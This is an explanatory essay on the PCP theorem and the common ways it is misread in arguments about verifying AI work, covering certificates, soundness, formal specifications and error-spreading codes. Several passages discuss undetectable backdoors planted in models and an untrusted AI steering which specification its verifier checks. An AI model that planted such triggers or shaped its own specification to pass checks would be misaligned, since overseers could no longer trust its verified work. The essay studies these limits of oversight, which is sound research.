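# Common misreadings of the PCP theorem in arguments about verifying AI

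## What the PCP theorem says

The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem is a result in computational complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or communication a problem requires. Six computer scientists proved it in two papers in 1992. The theorem applies to a large, precisely defined family of claims. Anyone with an ordinary proof of such a claim can rewrite it so that a checker can test it by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the original proof is. The checker's chance of accepting a false claim has an upper limit, and repeating the test with new random choices lowers that limit.

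Researchers have mostly used the theorem to prove that other problems are hard. Arora, in *How NP Got a New Definition*, gives the best-known consequence, which is that for many hard problems even computing an approximate solution is hard. More recently, the theorem has entered arguments about artificial intelligence. In the blog post *AI Agents Trustworthiness Through Adversarial Debate*, Ou (2026) discusses whether people can trust code written by AI agents, and concludes from the theorem that "you do not need to read the entire proof", since a tiny random sample is enough. Ou's own proposal is more careful, with a second agent attacking the code and a person inspecting the points still in dispute. But the inference is easy to generalise into the claim that a person can read a few bits of a program, legal analysis or research result from an AI system and know whether to trust it.

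The worry behind the claim is real. People already use AI systems for work that takes longer to check than anyone has time for, and some of that work may soon exceed what any checker understands. This problem is called scalable oversight. The AI safety textbook from CeSIA describes the goal as helping people give accurate feedback on a task even when it is too complex for the best human experts. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) looks for ways to let a person, or a model that costs less to run, confirm an AI system's work with less effort than redoing it. *How to Avoid Debate*, a conference paper from the same line of work, aims to verify that the output of powerful models "is aligned with our intentions". If reading a few randomly chosen bits of a proof settled all such questions, most of the problem would disappear. Whether it does depends on what the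 theorem requires of the claim being checked, the proof and the checker.

### Claims that come with a certificate

Complexity theorists describe checking as an exchange between two parties. An untrusted prover supplies a proof of a claim, and a trusted verifier with limited computing time decides whether to accept the claim. In the AI case, the powerful model is the prover, and the verifier is a weaker program or a person.

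A small logical formula shows how the exchange goes:

(x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₁ or x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or not x₃ or not x₄)

Each variable is either true or false, and each bracket is a clause. The prover claims that some setting of the four variables makes the whole formula true, and offers one in which x₁ and x₃ are true and x₂ and x₄ are false. The verifier checks each clause. The first holds because x₁ is true, the second because x₃ is true, and the third because x₂ is false, so the prover's claim is correct.

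Finding such a setting can be much harder than checking it. Four variables have only 16 settings, but 300 variables have 2³⁰⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and no known method avoids exponential growth on every formula. Checking a proposed setting takes only one pass through the clauses. A setting that satisfies the formula is a certificate, which is a string that shows a claim is true and that the verifier can check in full in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the claim's length.

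NP is the class of problems whose true claims all have certificates of this kind. An NP statement is a single claim from such a problem, such as "this formula has a satisfying setting", written in a formal language. The definition also requires the verifier to reject a false claim "no matter what" proof the prover writes, in the words of the University of Washington lecture notes *The PCP Theorem and Hardness of Approximation*.

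Formulas of this sort are called 3SAT formulas because each clause has three entries. Sudan (2009), one of the theorem's six discoverers, explains in the Communications of the ACM review article *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* that they can encode questions about mathematical proofs. For any formal system of logic, any assertion in it and any length N, there is a 3SAT formula, of length polynomial in N, that has a satisfying setting exactly when the assertion has a proof of length at most N. A method for checking that the formula can be satisfied is therefore also a method for checking that the assertion has such a proof, so popular accounts that speak of "any mathematical proof" are roughly right.

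A verifier can read the whole certificate. Sudan also considers one that picks a clause at random and looks up only its three variables. If the formula has no satisfying setting, any setting the prover offers must break at least one clause, so this verifier has some chance of finding a broken one. That chance can be tiny, because some unsatisfiable formulas have a setting that breaks only one clause. With a million clauses, a single draw would then catch the false claim with probability one in a million, and the verifier would need about 693,000 random draws for an even chance, which is little better than reading everything. The PCP theorem came out of the question of whether a verifier always needs this many checks. It doesn't, as long as the prover writes something other than the ordinary certificate.

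### The definition

The standard definition goes back to Arora and Safra's *Probabilistic Checking of Proofs* (1998), the journal version of one of the two 1992 papers. The verifier receives a claim x of length n and can look up any bit of a proof string π by giving its position.

1. The verifier reads x in full and tosses r(n) coins.
2. From x and the coins alone, it computes a list of q(n) positions in π.
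3. It reads the bits at those positions. Each reading is one query.
4. It runs a polynomial-time computation on what it has seen, and accepts or rejects.

In the published definition, the verifier chooses all its query positions before it reads any of them. Arora and Safra mention in a footnote that an early draft let later queries depend on earlier answers, and that this confused readers. The difference hardly matters for a small number of queries. Bun (2023) points out in his lecture notes, *PCP Theorem, Hardness of Approximation*, that a verifier can replace q queries that depend on earlier answers with 2^q queries chosen in advance.

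A problem belongs to the class PCP[r(n), q(n)] if it has a verifier that uses at most about r(n) coins and q(n) queries, up to a constant factor, and that satisfies two guarantees. Let L be the set of true claims, for instance all satisfiable formulas, and let V^π(x) stand for the verifier's run on claim x with access to proof π. In Bun's form the guarantees are:

Completeness: if x ∈ L, then ∃π such that Pr[V^π(x) accepts] = 1.

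Soundness: if x ∉ L, then ∀π, Pr[V^π(x) accepts] ≤ 1/2.

The symbol ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for every". The probability is over only the verifier's coin tosses. One half is a convention. Dinur and Harsha, in *Composition of low-error 2-query PCPs using decodable PCPs*, allow any constant δ below 1 in its place and call it the soundness error, the largest probability that the verifier accepts a false claim, whatever proof the prover offers. Sudan's "gap" is one minus the soundness error, or the smallest probability that the verifier rejects a false claim.

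Completeness means that every true claim has some proof that the verifier accepts regardless of its coin flips. The prover has to write such a proof. If it writes another string, the verifier may well reject the true claim without violating completeness.

The soundness condition applies to any string offered as a proof of a false claim, even one designed by an adversary with unlimited computing power who has studied the verifier's program. The string is fixed before the verifier tosses its coins, and the verifier rejects it for at least half of the possible tosses. The guarantee therefore doesn't assume that the prover's errors are honest, typical or scattered at random. This makes it much stronger than an ordinary spot check, which works well against carelessness but badly against someone who knows how to hide a fault.

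The guarantee is strong because "for every proof" comes before the coin tosses in the theorem's statement, so the proof is fixed before the verifier tosses its coins. If the prover could see the coins before writing the proof, it would have to get right only the few bits the verifier would read, and the guarantee would be very weak.

The soundness condition applies only to false claims. If a prover gives a flawed proof of a true claim, the definition sets no bound on how often the verifier accepts it. Some constructions guarantee more than the definition requires, but a reviewer who wants to check the reasoning as well as the conclusion cannot rely on the theorem's statement alone. Ou's summary, in which errors spread through the encoding "if the proof is wrong", does not distinguish flawed proofs from false claims.

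### The theorem

With the definition in place the theorem takes one line:

NP = PCP[O(log n), O(1)]

O(log n) means at most a constant times the logarithm of n, and O(1) means at most a constant. So a problem's true claims have certificates exactly when they have proofs that a verifier can test with very few coin flips and a fixed number of queries.

The equation combines two statements of very unequal difficulty. The easy one is that everything on the right is in NP. A verifier that tosses c·log₂ n coins has only nᶜ possible outcomes and reads at most q bits in each, so it can reach at most q·nᶜ positions in the proof, and the rest can be dropped. A verifier without coins could go through all the outcomes and accept only if each led to acceptance, which takes polynomial time. The probabilistically checkable proof is therefore itself a certificate, and a claim with no short certificate cannot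 have a proof of this kind. Bun proves this direction in a few lines, but tells his students that the converse, that everything in NP has such a proof, would take a few weeks to cover.

That harder direction was proved in stages. Lecture notes from the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research start with Babai and colleagues, who had shown that a prover can rewrite any proof so that a verifier can check it with a number of queries polynomial in the logarithm of its length. Arora and Safra then proved that NP equals PCP[log n, log n], and reduced the number of queries to just above the square root of log n. Immediately afterwards, Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy reduced it to a constant.

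According to the *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, Håstad showed in 1997 that the constant can be as small as three bits. Sudan adds that when the assertion is false, a verifier reading three bits finds a fault with probability almost one half. Thirty independent runs read ninety bits, whatever the length of the proof, and reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to roughly one in a billion.

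The constant covers only the bits the verifier reads from the proof. The verifier still reads the whole claim, and its running time can be any fixed power of the claim's length. The *State of the Art Report* describes the verifier as "poly-logarithmic", which would make it far faster, but Arora and Safra observe that a verifier needs linear time just to read its input. Babai and colleagues avoided this limit by changing the model so that the verifier receives the claim, as well as the proof, in an error-correcting code.

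A standard PCP verifier reads the whole claim and checks the proof with a few queries. Having to read the claim matters little for a short theorem with a long proof, but it matters a good deal for software. Suppose an AI system writes a program and claims that it meets a formal specification. The program is part of the claim, so the verifier reads every line of the code and saves only on reading the correctness proof. That saving can be large, since such proofs can be much longer than the programs they are about, but it does not let the verifier trust code after reading only a few characters of it.

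### The popular versions

Most people learn the PCP theorem from a one-sentence summary about checking long proofs quickly, not as an equation between two complexity classes. Most published summaries are more accurate than their reputation suggests. They usually state the theorem's conditions, but only in one or two words that later writers leave out.

Quanta Magazine's 2022 article *How Computer Scientists Learned to Reinvent the Proof* begins with a restaurant bill for a million diners. It says there is always a way "to reformat a bill" so that a guest can check it with a few queries instead of adding up every line. The reformatting is essential. If the restaurant has overcharged on one line of the original bill, a guest who samples twenty lines has a 1 in 50,000 chance of finding the mistake. The restaurant has to prepare a different document for the guest to spot-check, just as the prover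 must "encode a proof in a new form". The article also explains that the result extends to computations and mathematical proofs because both come with a "receipt", a record of the steps taken, and it notes that the verifier never reaches perfect certainty. The article therefore covers the certificate, the encoding and the chance of error, but its subtitle, "Why verify every line of a proof, when just a few checks will do?", mentions none of them.

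Sudan's article is more explicit about the format than the other popular accounts. He imagines a reviewer who reads only a few random sentences of a paper, and he says that "current day formats of proofs do not allow such simple checks". This reviewer could miss a single well-hidden error, as in the familiar "proofs" that 1 = 2. For the checks to work, the author must first "rewrite the proof in the prescribed format". In the acknowledgments, Sudan jokingly thanks the reviewers for catching mathematical errors although the article was not in PCP format.

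The same article contains the sentence most likely to lead readers to the wider reading. Sudan writes that convincing evidence matters "in all walks of life", and that PCPs raise the possibility that in all such cases people could assess evidence in far less time than its volume would suggest. He calls it a possibility, and he is speaking of evidence that someone has put into the right form. But because Sudan helped prove the theorem, a reader who remembers the phrase "all walks of life" could understandably think the theorem covers a consultant's report.

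Researchers on Pepper, a project that set out to turn this theory into working systems, write on its website that a verifier could, "in principle", judge whether a mathematical proof is correct after reading "only a few bits of that proof". The words "in principle" acknowledge a practical limit, which they explain in the next paragraph. The PCPs in the theoretical literature were "not remotely practical", because a server would need trillions of years to produce one. But the words "that proof" leave out that the proof must first be rewritten. A reader would naturally suppose that the few bits come from the original proof.

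Bun needs only a short sentence to avoid the problem. Every theorem with an efficiently checkable proof, he writes, "also has one" that a verifier can check probabilistically by reading three lines. The "also" makes it plain that there are two proofs. ("Lines" is a loose word for bits, but that does no harm.)

People began stretching the theorem from proofs to other work soon after it appeared. In *Where computers prove incapable*, published in The Independent in November 1993, Ince (1993) reported that researchers had found the mathematical version of ultrasonic testing, a series of transformations to the text of a proof that make any errors more visible. This describes the encoding rather well for a newspaper. Ince then promised a substantial cut in the checking of ultra-reliable software, such as the programs that control nuclear power stations. His example was much closer to the theorem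 than most of today's, because engineers who use formal methods do write specifications and proofs in mathematics. Even so, someone must first produce a complete formal proof that the software is correct, which Ince describes as the long and error-prone part.

These accounts omit different conditions, so the full set is collected here. Each condition corresponds to part of the definition.

1. The claim is formal, and if it is true it has a short certificate. This is the NP on the left of the equation.
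2. The prover writes the proof in a special code, one in which a false claim leaves faults nearly everywhere. The "there exists" in the completeness line refers to this encoded string, and the ordinary certificate will not do in its place.
3. The prover fixes the whole proof before the verifier draws its random questions, because "for every proof" comes before the probability.
4. What the verifier gets is a bound on its chance of accepting a false claim, and the bound holds only over its own coin tosses.
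5. The verifier is a computer program that can carry out every check by itself. Chiesa and colleagues note that efficient verification is impossible in general once the correctness of an answer depends on an oracle, a black box such as a person's judgement that the program can question but whose workings nobody can write down.

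## The claim must be formal and have a short certificate

The PCP theorem covers NP statements, but many of the things people want to know about an AI system are either formal claims with no known short certificate or claims with no formal version at all. The loose reading of the theorem, "any claim can be checked", is closest to right in mathematics, but even there the claim has to change before a verifier can check it.

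### Turning a theorem into an NP statement

A mathematician who announces a theorem asserts that some formula φ is true. A verifier cannot test truth directly, so the claim has to be narrowed to one about proof: φ has a proof of at most n symbols in a formal system S, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving new lines from earlier ones. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) writes this as S ⊢ₙ φ. The proof is the certificate. The verifier checks that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules, and that the last line is φ, which takes no insight into the mathematics. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), a proposal to control advanced AI through mathematical proof, mentions that the formal system Metamath has a checker of only 300 lines of Python, whose running time is proportional to the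 proof's length.

The bound is on the number of symbols, not lines, because a line can be any length. A three-line proof could be too long to store on any physical computer.

Without the bound, the claim would be "φ is provable in S", which is much harder to test. Turing proved in 1936 that no machine can take an arbitrary formula and eventually report whether it is provable (discussed in the blog post *godels lost letter*, 2009). A machine can try every string in turn and will find a proof if there is one. If there is none, the search never ends, so the machine can never report that no proof exists. With a bound the search is finite, though the number of candidate strings still grows exponentially with n. In a March 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked how quickly the work of deciding such bounded questions has to grow. Urquhart (2014), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory*,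 writes that this can be seen as the first formulation of the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

*Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver* (Lacerda, 2014) shows that if a formula φ has a proof, there is a limit on how long its shortest proof can be, but no program can compute this limit from φ. The limit depends on the Busy Beaver function, the longest time that any program of a given size can run before it stops. A program that tries strings until it finds a proof of φ is only slightly longer than φ. If φ has a proof, the program stops within the Busy Beaver time for its size, which also limits the length of the proof it finds. The Busy Beaver function grows faster than any computable function, so the limit does not help a verifier.

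Short formulas can also have enormous proofs. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) gives a family of examples. Each is a formula of the form "no proof in T of at most m symbols ends in a contradiction", where T is a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and m is a number. Writing m takes about log m digits, so the formula's length grows only logarithmically with m. But for large m, its shortest proof in T has at least m^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0. With m = 10¹⁰⁰, the formula could fit on a page, and if ε were one half, its proof would need at least 10⁵⁰ symbols. A verifier limited to time polynomial in the formula's length could not read the whole proof once m is large enough.

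For the same reason, theorists write n in the claim as a row of n marks instead of a decimal number. In NP, the verifier's time limit depends on the length of the claim. If n were in decimal, the short claim "φ has a proof of at most 10¹⁰⁰ symbols" could have a certificate too long for the verifier to read. The 3SAT translation in Sudan's article has the same effect, since the formula it produces is as long as the proof it describes, up to a polynomial.

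The bounded claim can be false while φ is true, because a theorem with no proof of n symbols may still have one of n + 1. If φ does have a short proof, the proof establishes φ only to the extent that the axioms of S are true. In ordinary mathematics, few people worry about the axioms. For a claim about an AI system's effect on the world, the axioms would include assumptions about that world, which can easily be wrong.

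### What the theorem adds to ordinary checking

Every claim the PCP theorem covers could already be checked in full. In an MIT lecture, the cryptographer Yael Kalai introduces PCPs by starting from an ordinary NP certificate, which the prover converts into the PCP. If nobody can describe a full check of a claim, even a slow one, the prover has nothing to convert.

In the discussion under Wentworth (2024), *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth traces the popular idea that verifying a solution is easier than finding one to the study of NP, which contains only problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Accurately stated, he writes, verification is easier than generation among problems for which verification is easy, "a less impressive claim, when you put it like that". People who cite the PCP theorem as a reason to expect that an AI system's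 work will be checkable make the same mistake, because the theorem assumes that the work is already checkable.

One commenter in that discussion points out, as an apparent counterexample, that polynomial-time verifiers with PCPs can handle NEXP, a class of problems whose certificates may be exponentially long. Such a verifier can check claims whose certificates are too long for it to read, but the prover has to supply an exponentially long proof. A table with one entry for each possible 1,000-bit input has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, which no prover could store, however intelligent.

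### Three claims about an AI system

The claim "this program returned this output on this input" meets the condition. Its formal version names the program, the input, the output and a limit on the number of steps. The step limit does the same job as the bound on proof length. The certificate is a record of the computer's memory after each step, and the verifier checks that each state follows from the one before. A verifier with enough time could instead rerun the program.

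A neural network's response to a prompt is a computation of this kind, a long, fixed sequence of mostly multiplications and additions. The formal claim has to include the network's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and any random numbers the system used to choose its words. Engineers have built proof systems for such claims. These systems prove that a particular model gave a particular answer, and the proof is valid even if the answer is false.

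"This network never gives a bad output on any input" is much harder, even on the generous assumption that someone has written a program B that correctly sorts outputs into good and bad. If C is the network, the claim becomes:

for every input x, B(C(x)) = good

If a claim such as "this circuit never outputs 1" is false, a single bad input shows it, but a certificate that it is true has to account for every input, and a network that takes 1,000 bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Such claims belong to a class called coNP, in which every false claim has a short certificate that it is false. Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP differ, and if they do, some true claims of this kind have no short certificate in any proof system. *Proof Complexity and Feasible Interpolation* (2025) states the equivalent fact about logic, that a proof system with polynomial-length proofs of every valid formula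 of classical propositional logic exists if and only if coNP equals NP. Claiming that a circuit never outputs 1 is the same as claiming that a particular formula is valid, meaning true under every setting of its variables.

Testing a network on a random sample of inputs only superficially resembles what a PCP verifier does. A PCP verifier samples positions in an encoded proof, and the encoding spreads the faults of a false claim through the whole string. Nothing spreads out a network's bad inputs like this. If the network misbehaves only on one particular 1,000-bit string, a million random tests will almost certainly miss it. Someone could also put the bad input there on purpose. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the write-up of an October 2025 talk, Aaronson describes 2022 work by Goldwasser and colleagues, who argue that for certain classes of model an attacker can plant a hidden trigger that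 nobody can feasibly detect. Other researchers have since found technical problems in that work, and Aaronson thinks the situation needs more study.

Researchers don't yet know whether useful certificates might exist for such claims anyway. Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, considers a network that takes 2n bits and returns n numbers, and calls an output bad if all n numbers are negative. In a random network each number is negative about half the time, so an input gives a bad output with probability around 2⁻ⁿ. There are 2²ⁿ inputs, so about 2ⁿ of them should give bad outputs, and it would be an astonishing coincidence if none did. Christiano's no-coincidence conjecture is that whenever a network has no bad outputs, there is a reason for it, and a short certificate that distinguishes the network from a random one with, say, 99% confidence.

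Jacob Hilton, who works on the conjecture, says it stops at 99% because a certificate scheme that was right about every network would imply that NP equals coNP, which he doesn't believe. Aaronson is sceptical of even the weaker version. He suspects that when a network has no bad outputs, the reason might usually be inscrutable, and no short certificate would capture it. He and his student John Dunbar have worked out for which random networks the question makes sense, but have not yet answered it.

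Even a proof of the conjecture would give a weaker guarantee than the PCP theorem's soundness condition, which holds for every false claim, including those an adversary picks. The 99% is a share of random networks. Trained networks and networks that an adversary has built to look safe are not random, so the figure doesn't limit how often they could wrongly pass.

These results concern networks in general, and particular programs can be easy to verify. Suppose a program's last step runs B on its output and replaces the output with a blank if B classifies it as bad, and suppose B classifies a blank as good. A proof that this program never returns a bad output takes a few lines, whatever the rest of the program does. The difficulty then lies entirely in choosing B.

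### "This plan is good for us"

The third claim has no B. Wentworth, using the example of shopping for a fridge, points out that he could not write down a Boolean circuit (for this purpose, much like the 3SAT formula above) that has a satisfying setting exactly when a given fridge is the best one for him according to his own long-term values. Even a circuit containing a perfect physical simulation of him would not help, because his long-term values are neither what he says he wants nor what his choices reveal. He concludes that the question of whether a fridge is the best one for him is "decidedly not in NP".

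He then supposes that an AI system hands him a mathematical proof that this fridge is the best one for him. The proof must start from assumptions about his values, and he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether those assumptions are correct. He could confirm that every line follows from the one before and still not know whether to buy the fridge. A PCP would let him confirm this faster, but it wouldn't help him check the assumptions.

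One reply in the discussion agrees that the question is not in NP, but says this is because it has not been stated as a formal problem, not because it would take too much computing. Counting how many settings satisfy a formula is a formal problem that most theorists believe is outside NP, because they know of no short certificate for the count. It can still be solved by trying every setting and keeping a tally. Choosing a fridge is not a computational problem until somebody writes down a function that scores fridges. If that function were quick to compute, the problem would be easy, since a program could score every fridge in the shop and take the highest. A better proof system might help with the counting problem, but it can't help with choosing a fridge until somebody defines the problem formally.

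Aaronson raises the same objection about AI. OpenAI's alignment team recruited him in 2022 partly to find out whether results such as the PCP theorem could show how a weak but trustworthy verifier might force a powerful, untrustworthy AI to tell the truth. He points out that such theorems require a mathematical version of the statement being tested. Of formalising "this AI will be nice and will do what I want", he asks: "Isn't that, like, 90% of the problem?" He still hopes that something will come of the approach, but his objection is decisive as a point about the theorem, because the verifier's program takes a formal claim x as its input and here there is none.

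A claim can fail the theorem's condition and still be easy to check. Several people objected to Wentworth that a buyer can tell that a chair is comfortable or a water bottle watertight without knowing how to make either. They are right, and much useful work from AI systems may be like this. But the buyer checks by sitting in the chair and filling the bottle, and the PCP theorem neither supports nor casts doubt on that kind of checking. Wentworth's answer is that some faults, such as a desk that slowly causes neck pain, are hard to notice in the shop, and that if even one property is both necessary for safety and hard to verify, people cannot safely hand the work over.

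### Safety properties that people can specify

Tegmark and Omohundro accept that some goals are hard to formalise, and propose starting with others. Their plan builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1998. In this approach, a program comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification. Powerful hardware would run only programs whose proofs passed the check. An untrusted AI could write both the program and the proof, but people would control the specification and the AI would have no influence over the proof-checker. The AI is the prover and the proof-checker is the verifier, and the claims are NP statements once the length of the proofs is bounded.

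For their first targets they choose requirements that they consider already well specified, rather than ones like "don't drive humanity extinct". They write that it is "quite easy" to state formally that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, and they also list the security of blockchains, private communications and critical infrastructure. This addresses Aaronson's objection, because a guarantee that no intruder can steal a dangerous model's weights would be worth having even if nobody formalises niceness.

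The plan also has a way around the coNP problem. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the programs people deploy will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. AI systems would instead discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code with a proof attached. The plan then needs certificates only for programs written with a proof in mind, not for arbitrary networks. However, the hardware would reject even safe programs if they lacked a proof. The plan also requires the knowledge in large networks to survive the rewriting, which they present as a hope.

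One step in their case for the plan overlooks the length bound. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in all models has a proof. Since computers have finitely many states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, somebody can violate it. That is correct if proofs can be any length, because a finite system can always be checked case by case. But a device with 1,000 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, so nobody could write out such a proof. A system can therefore be safe and still have no proof short enough to use. Failure to find a proof is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the system has a flaw.

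The login example is also less simple than it sounds. A thief with a stolen password has valid credentials, so a system that lets the thief in satisfies the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro give a better example, reporting that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A launch system with that code would have met the requirement "no launch without the correct code", even though the code was easy to guess.

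Physical devices add another gap between the specification and the device. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack in which someone adds a hidden capacitor to a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a back door. A proof about the chip's logical design would remain valid, because the capacitor is not in the design. Their list of open challenges includes bounding the errors that arise when a formal model stands in for a physical system. Until someone has those bounds, how well a proof about the model applies to the machine depends on how closely the two match, which is an empirical question.

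Their proposal also covers much more than logins. In their scenario of a terrorist attack with an engineered virus, AI systems for biochemistry would refuse to produce any design that was not "provably safe for humans". That requirement is much closer to Wentworth's fridge than to a password check, since it needs a formal account of what a molecule does inside a human body and which of its effects count as harm. The proposal is strongest where people have already defined a digital boundary. It doesn't show that combining such boundaries would make an AI system safe overall. Wentworth's candidates for the hard problems that remain include strategic deception and whether a system's notion of "human" or "dead" extends to new cases the way ours does, and no one has a formal specification of either.

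### Reading the claim

Kalai tells her students that a PCP verifier has to read the whole claim because if it skips even one bit, it isn't clear what the prover is proving. Constructions called PCPs of proximity let the verifier read just part of the claim, but they guarantee only that the string the prover offered is close to some true claim.

Closeness can be worthless for a specification, because deleting "not" changes a tiny fraction of a long document and can reverse its meaning. The prover could deliver a program that meets a specification one symbol away from the one its customer wanted, and the verifier would be allowed to accept. Encoding the claim with an error-correcting code removes this problem, because the encodings of two different claims differ in many places. But a trusted party then has to read the original claim to encode it.

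To check a claim about a network with 100 billion weights, the verifier must read all 100 billion numbers before making its handful of queries to the proof, which is feasible for a machine. It is harder for a person to read the formal claim and decide whether it is the claim they care about.

Suppose a customer wants a program f that sorts lists of numbers, and writes the specification "for every list L, f(L) is in ascending order". A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two numbers out of order. The prover can give a valid proof that the program meets the specification, and the verifier will correctly accept it on every run. The customer also needed to specify that f(L) contains the same numbers as L, each the same number of times. Reducing the soundness error would not reveal this omission, because soundness only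 concerns false claims.

A specification for sorting needs two conditions, and most programmers would notice if one were missing. For realistic software, Wentworth thinks that writing what he wants in a formal verification language takes at least as much work as writing the code, and he expects that a good security specialist would be very suspicious of the assumptions behind the result. Having the AI system draft the specification would save work. Tegmark and Omohundro would leave this step to humans, with AI helping to make sure that the specification includes every desirable property. If the same untrusted model helps with the specification and writes the program and the proof, the prover can influence which claim the verifier checks, and can pass by proposing a claim that is true but not quite what the humans wanted.

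People can partly guard against flawed specifications by keeping them short enough to read in full and testing them on programs that should obviously fail, such as one that returns an empty list. They can also have a separate system look for bad programs that pass. This is all ordinary review, and the PCP theorem doesn't make any of it shorter.

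## The proof must be rewritten in an error-spreading code

In the PCP theorem, the prover first rewrites the proof in a code that turns a single fault into faults in a large share of the possible checks, and the verifier samples the rewritten version. Suppose an AI system has written a 10,000-step formal proof of an agreed formal claim. The theorem doesn't justify trusting the conclusion after checking a few of those steps at random, because they come from the original proof.

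### Sampling the proof as written

Suppose one step in a 10,000-step proof is invalid. If the reviewer checks 20 different steps chosen at random, each together with the earlier steps it relies on, the chance of finding the fault is 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. The reviewer would have to check 5,000 steps for a 50% chance of finding it, and 9,900 for a 99% chance.

A single invalid step can let a proof reach any conclusion. In the familiar "proofs" that 1 = 2, one line divides by an expression that equals zero, and every later line follows correctly from the ones before it. Many of those later lines are false, but a reviewer who just checks whether each line follows will find an error only at the division.

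Bégassat gives a larger example in *Can a Proof be Checked Without Reading it?*, a blog post for a blockchain company. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by lines, called edges. A 3-colouring gives each vertex one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Suppose a prover's colouring of a graph with a billion edges breaks this rule at only one edge. A verifier that checks 1,000 random edges has a one-in-a-million chance of finding that edge.

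Reading random bits of a certificate is even worse than running random checks on it. Bun warns students against a verifier that reads a few random bits of a setting of the variables and rejects only if those bits break a clause of the formula. Suppose the formula has 10,000 variables and the setting breaks one clause, which contains three variables. A verifier that reads 20 random bits notices only if it reads all three of those variables, which happens about once in 146 million tries.

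Ordinary sampling works when faults are common. If a tenth of the steps are bad, 20 random checks find at least one of them 88% of the time. If all 20 checks pass, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 14% of the steps are bad. For many goods, buyers need only this kind of evidence. Bégassat imagines a maker of rubber ducks that tests a few hundred from its factory lines, which can show that few ducks are faulty but not that every duck in a delivery is sound. A proof is valid only if every step is, so showing that few steps are bad does not show that the proof is valid.

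### What an error-correcting code does

An error-correcting code turns a message into a longer string, such that the strings for any two different messages differ in many positions (Trevisan 2004, *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity*). Engineers developed these codes for noisy channels, so that a receiver could recover the message even when some symbols arrived wrong. In 1971 the space probe Mariner 9 sent photographs of Mars to Earth in a code closely related to the one below.

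An error-spreading code can encode a message of three bits, a, b and c, by recording the parity of each of the eight subsets of these bits. The parity is 0 if the subset contains an even number of ones and 1 if it contains an odd number. The table shows the encodings of 101 and 111, two messages that differ only in b.

| Subset | none | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
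| Encoding of 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Encoding of 111 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Different? | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |

Changing one bit of the message, say b, changes four of the eight positions, the ones whose subsets contain b. For messages of any length, the encodings of two different messages also differ in exactly half of their positions. If d is a bit in which the messages differ, each subset without d can be paired with the same subset plus d, and exactly one of the two parities in each pair changes between the messages.

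If a certificate has one wrong bit, its encoding differs from that of the corrected certificate in half of all positions. The verifier can't check the certificate by comparing the two encodings, because it doesn't have the corrected certificate. The prover can also write a string that encodes no message, or one that encodes a message that isn't a valid certificate, so the verifier needs a test for each case.

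### Testing that the string is close to a codeword

A codeword is a string that the code produces from some message. To test whether a string is a codeword, the verifier picks two random subsets, S and T, and reads the parities the string lists for S, for T, and for the subset of bits in exactly one of them. In a codeword, the first two parities add up to the third, counting 1 + 1 as 0, because any bit in both S and T counts twice and cancels out. With the encoding of 101, for example, S might be {a, b} and T might be {b, c}. Both parities are 1, so their sum is 0, which matches the entry for {a, c}.

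If the prover changes the entry for {a} in this encoding from 1 to 0, the test fails for 18 of the 64 possible choices of S and T. Trevisan traces such tests to work by Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld on checking whether a program computes a function correctly. Later researchers recognised that these tests can detect errors in an encoded string without reading all of it. Trevisan calls codes that can be tested this way the "combinatorial core" of PCPs.

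In a very long codeword, a few altered positions will usually escape the test. The prover might alter the positions it expects the verifier to need, so the verifier doesn't read them directly. To learn the parity of a subset S, the verifier picks a random subset R, then reads the parity of R and the parity of the bits that are in exactly one of R and S. The sum of the two is the parity of S. Each of the two positions is individually equally likely to be any position in the string, so a prover that has corrupted 1% of the string can spoil at most 2% of such readings, wherever it puts the corruption. *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2026) uses this trick, called self-correction, at several points in its verifier.

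### Testing that the message satisfies the claim

A string can be a perfect codeword and still encode a useless message. Suppose the claim is that some three bits satisfy these equations, where 1 + 1 again counts as 0:

a + b = 1
b + c = 1
a + c = 1

The claim is false, because adding all three equations gives 0 = 1. The prover offers 101 anyway, which satisfies every equation except a + c = 1. A verifier that checks one equation at random finds the fault a third of the time. If there were 10,000 equations and the message broke only one, the verifier would find the fault one time in 10,000, which is the same problem that ordinary sampling has.

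The verifier can do much better by tossing a coin for each equation and adding up the equations whose coins come up heads. If the message breaks any equations, the total is wrong when the sum includes an odd number of the broken ones, which happens half the time whether there are three equations or 10,000. Suppose the coins pick a + b = 1 and a + c = 1. The two a's cancel, leaving b + c = 0. The encoding contains every parity, so the verifier can look up the parity of b and c. The entry is 1, so the verifier rejects.

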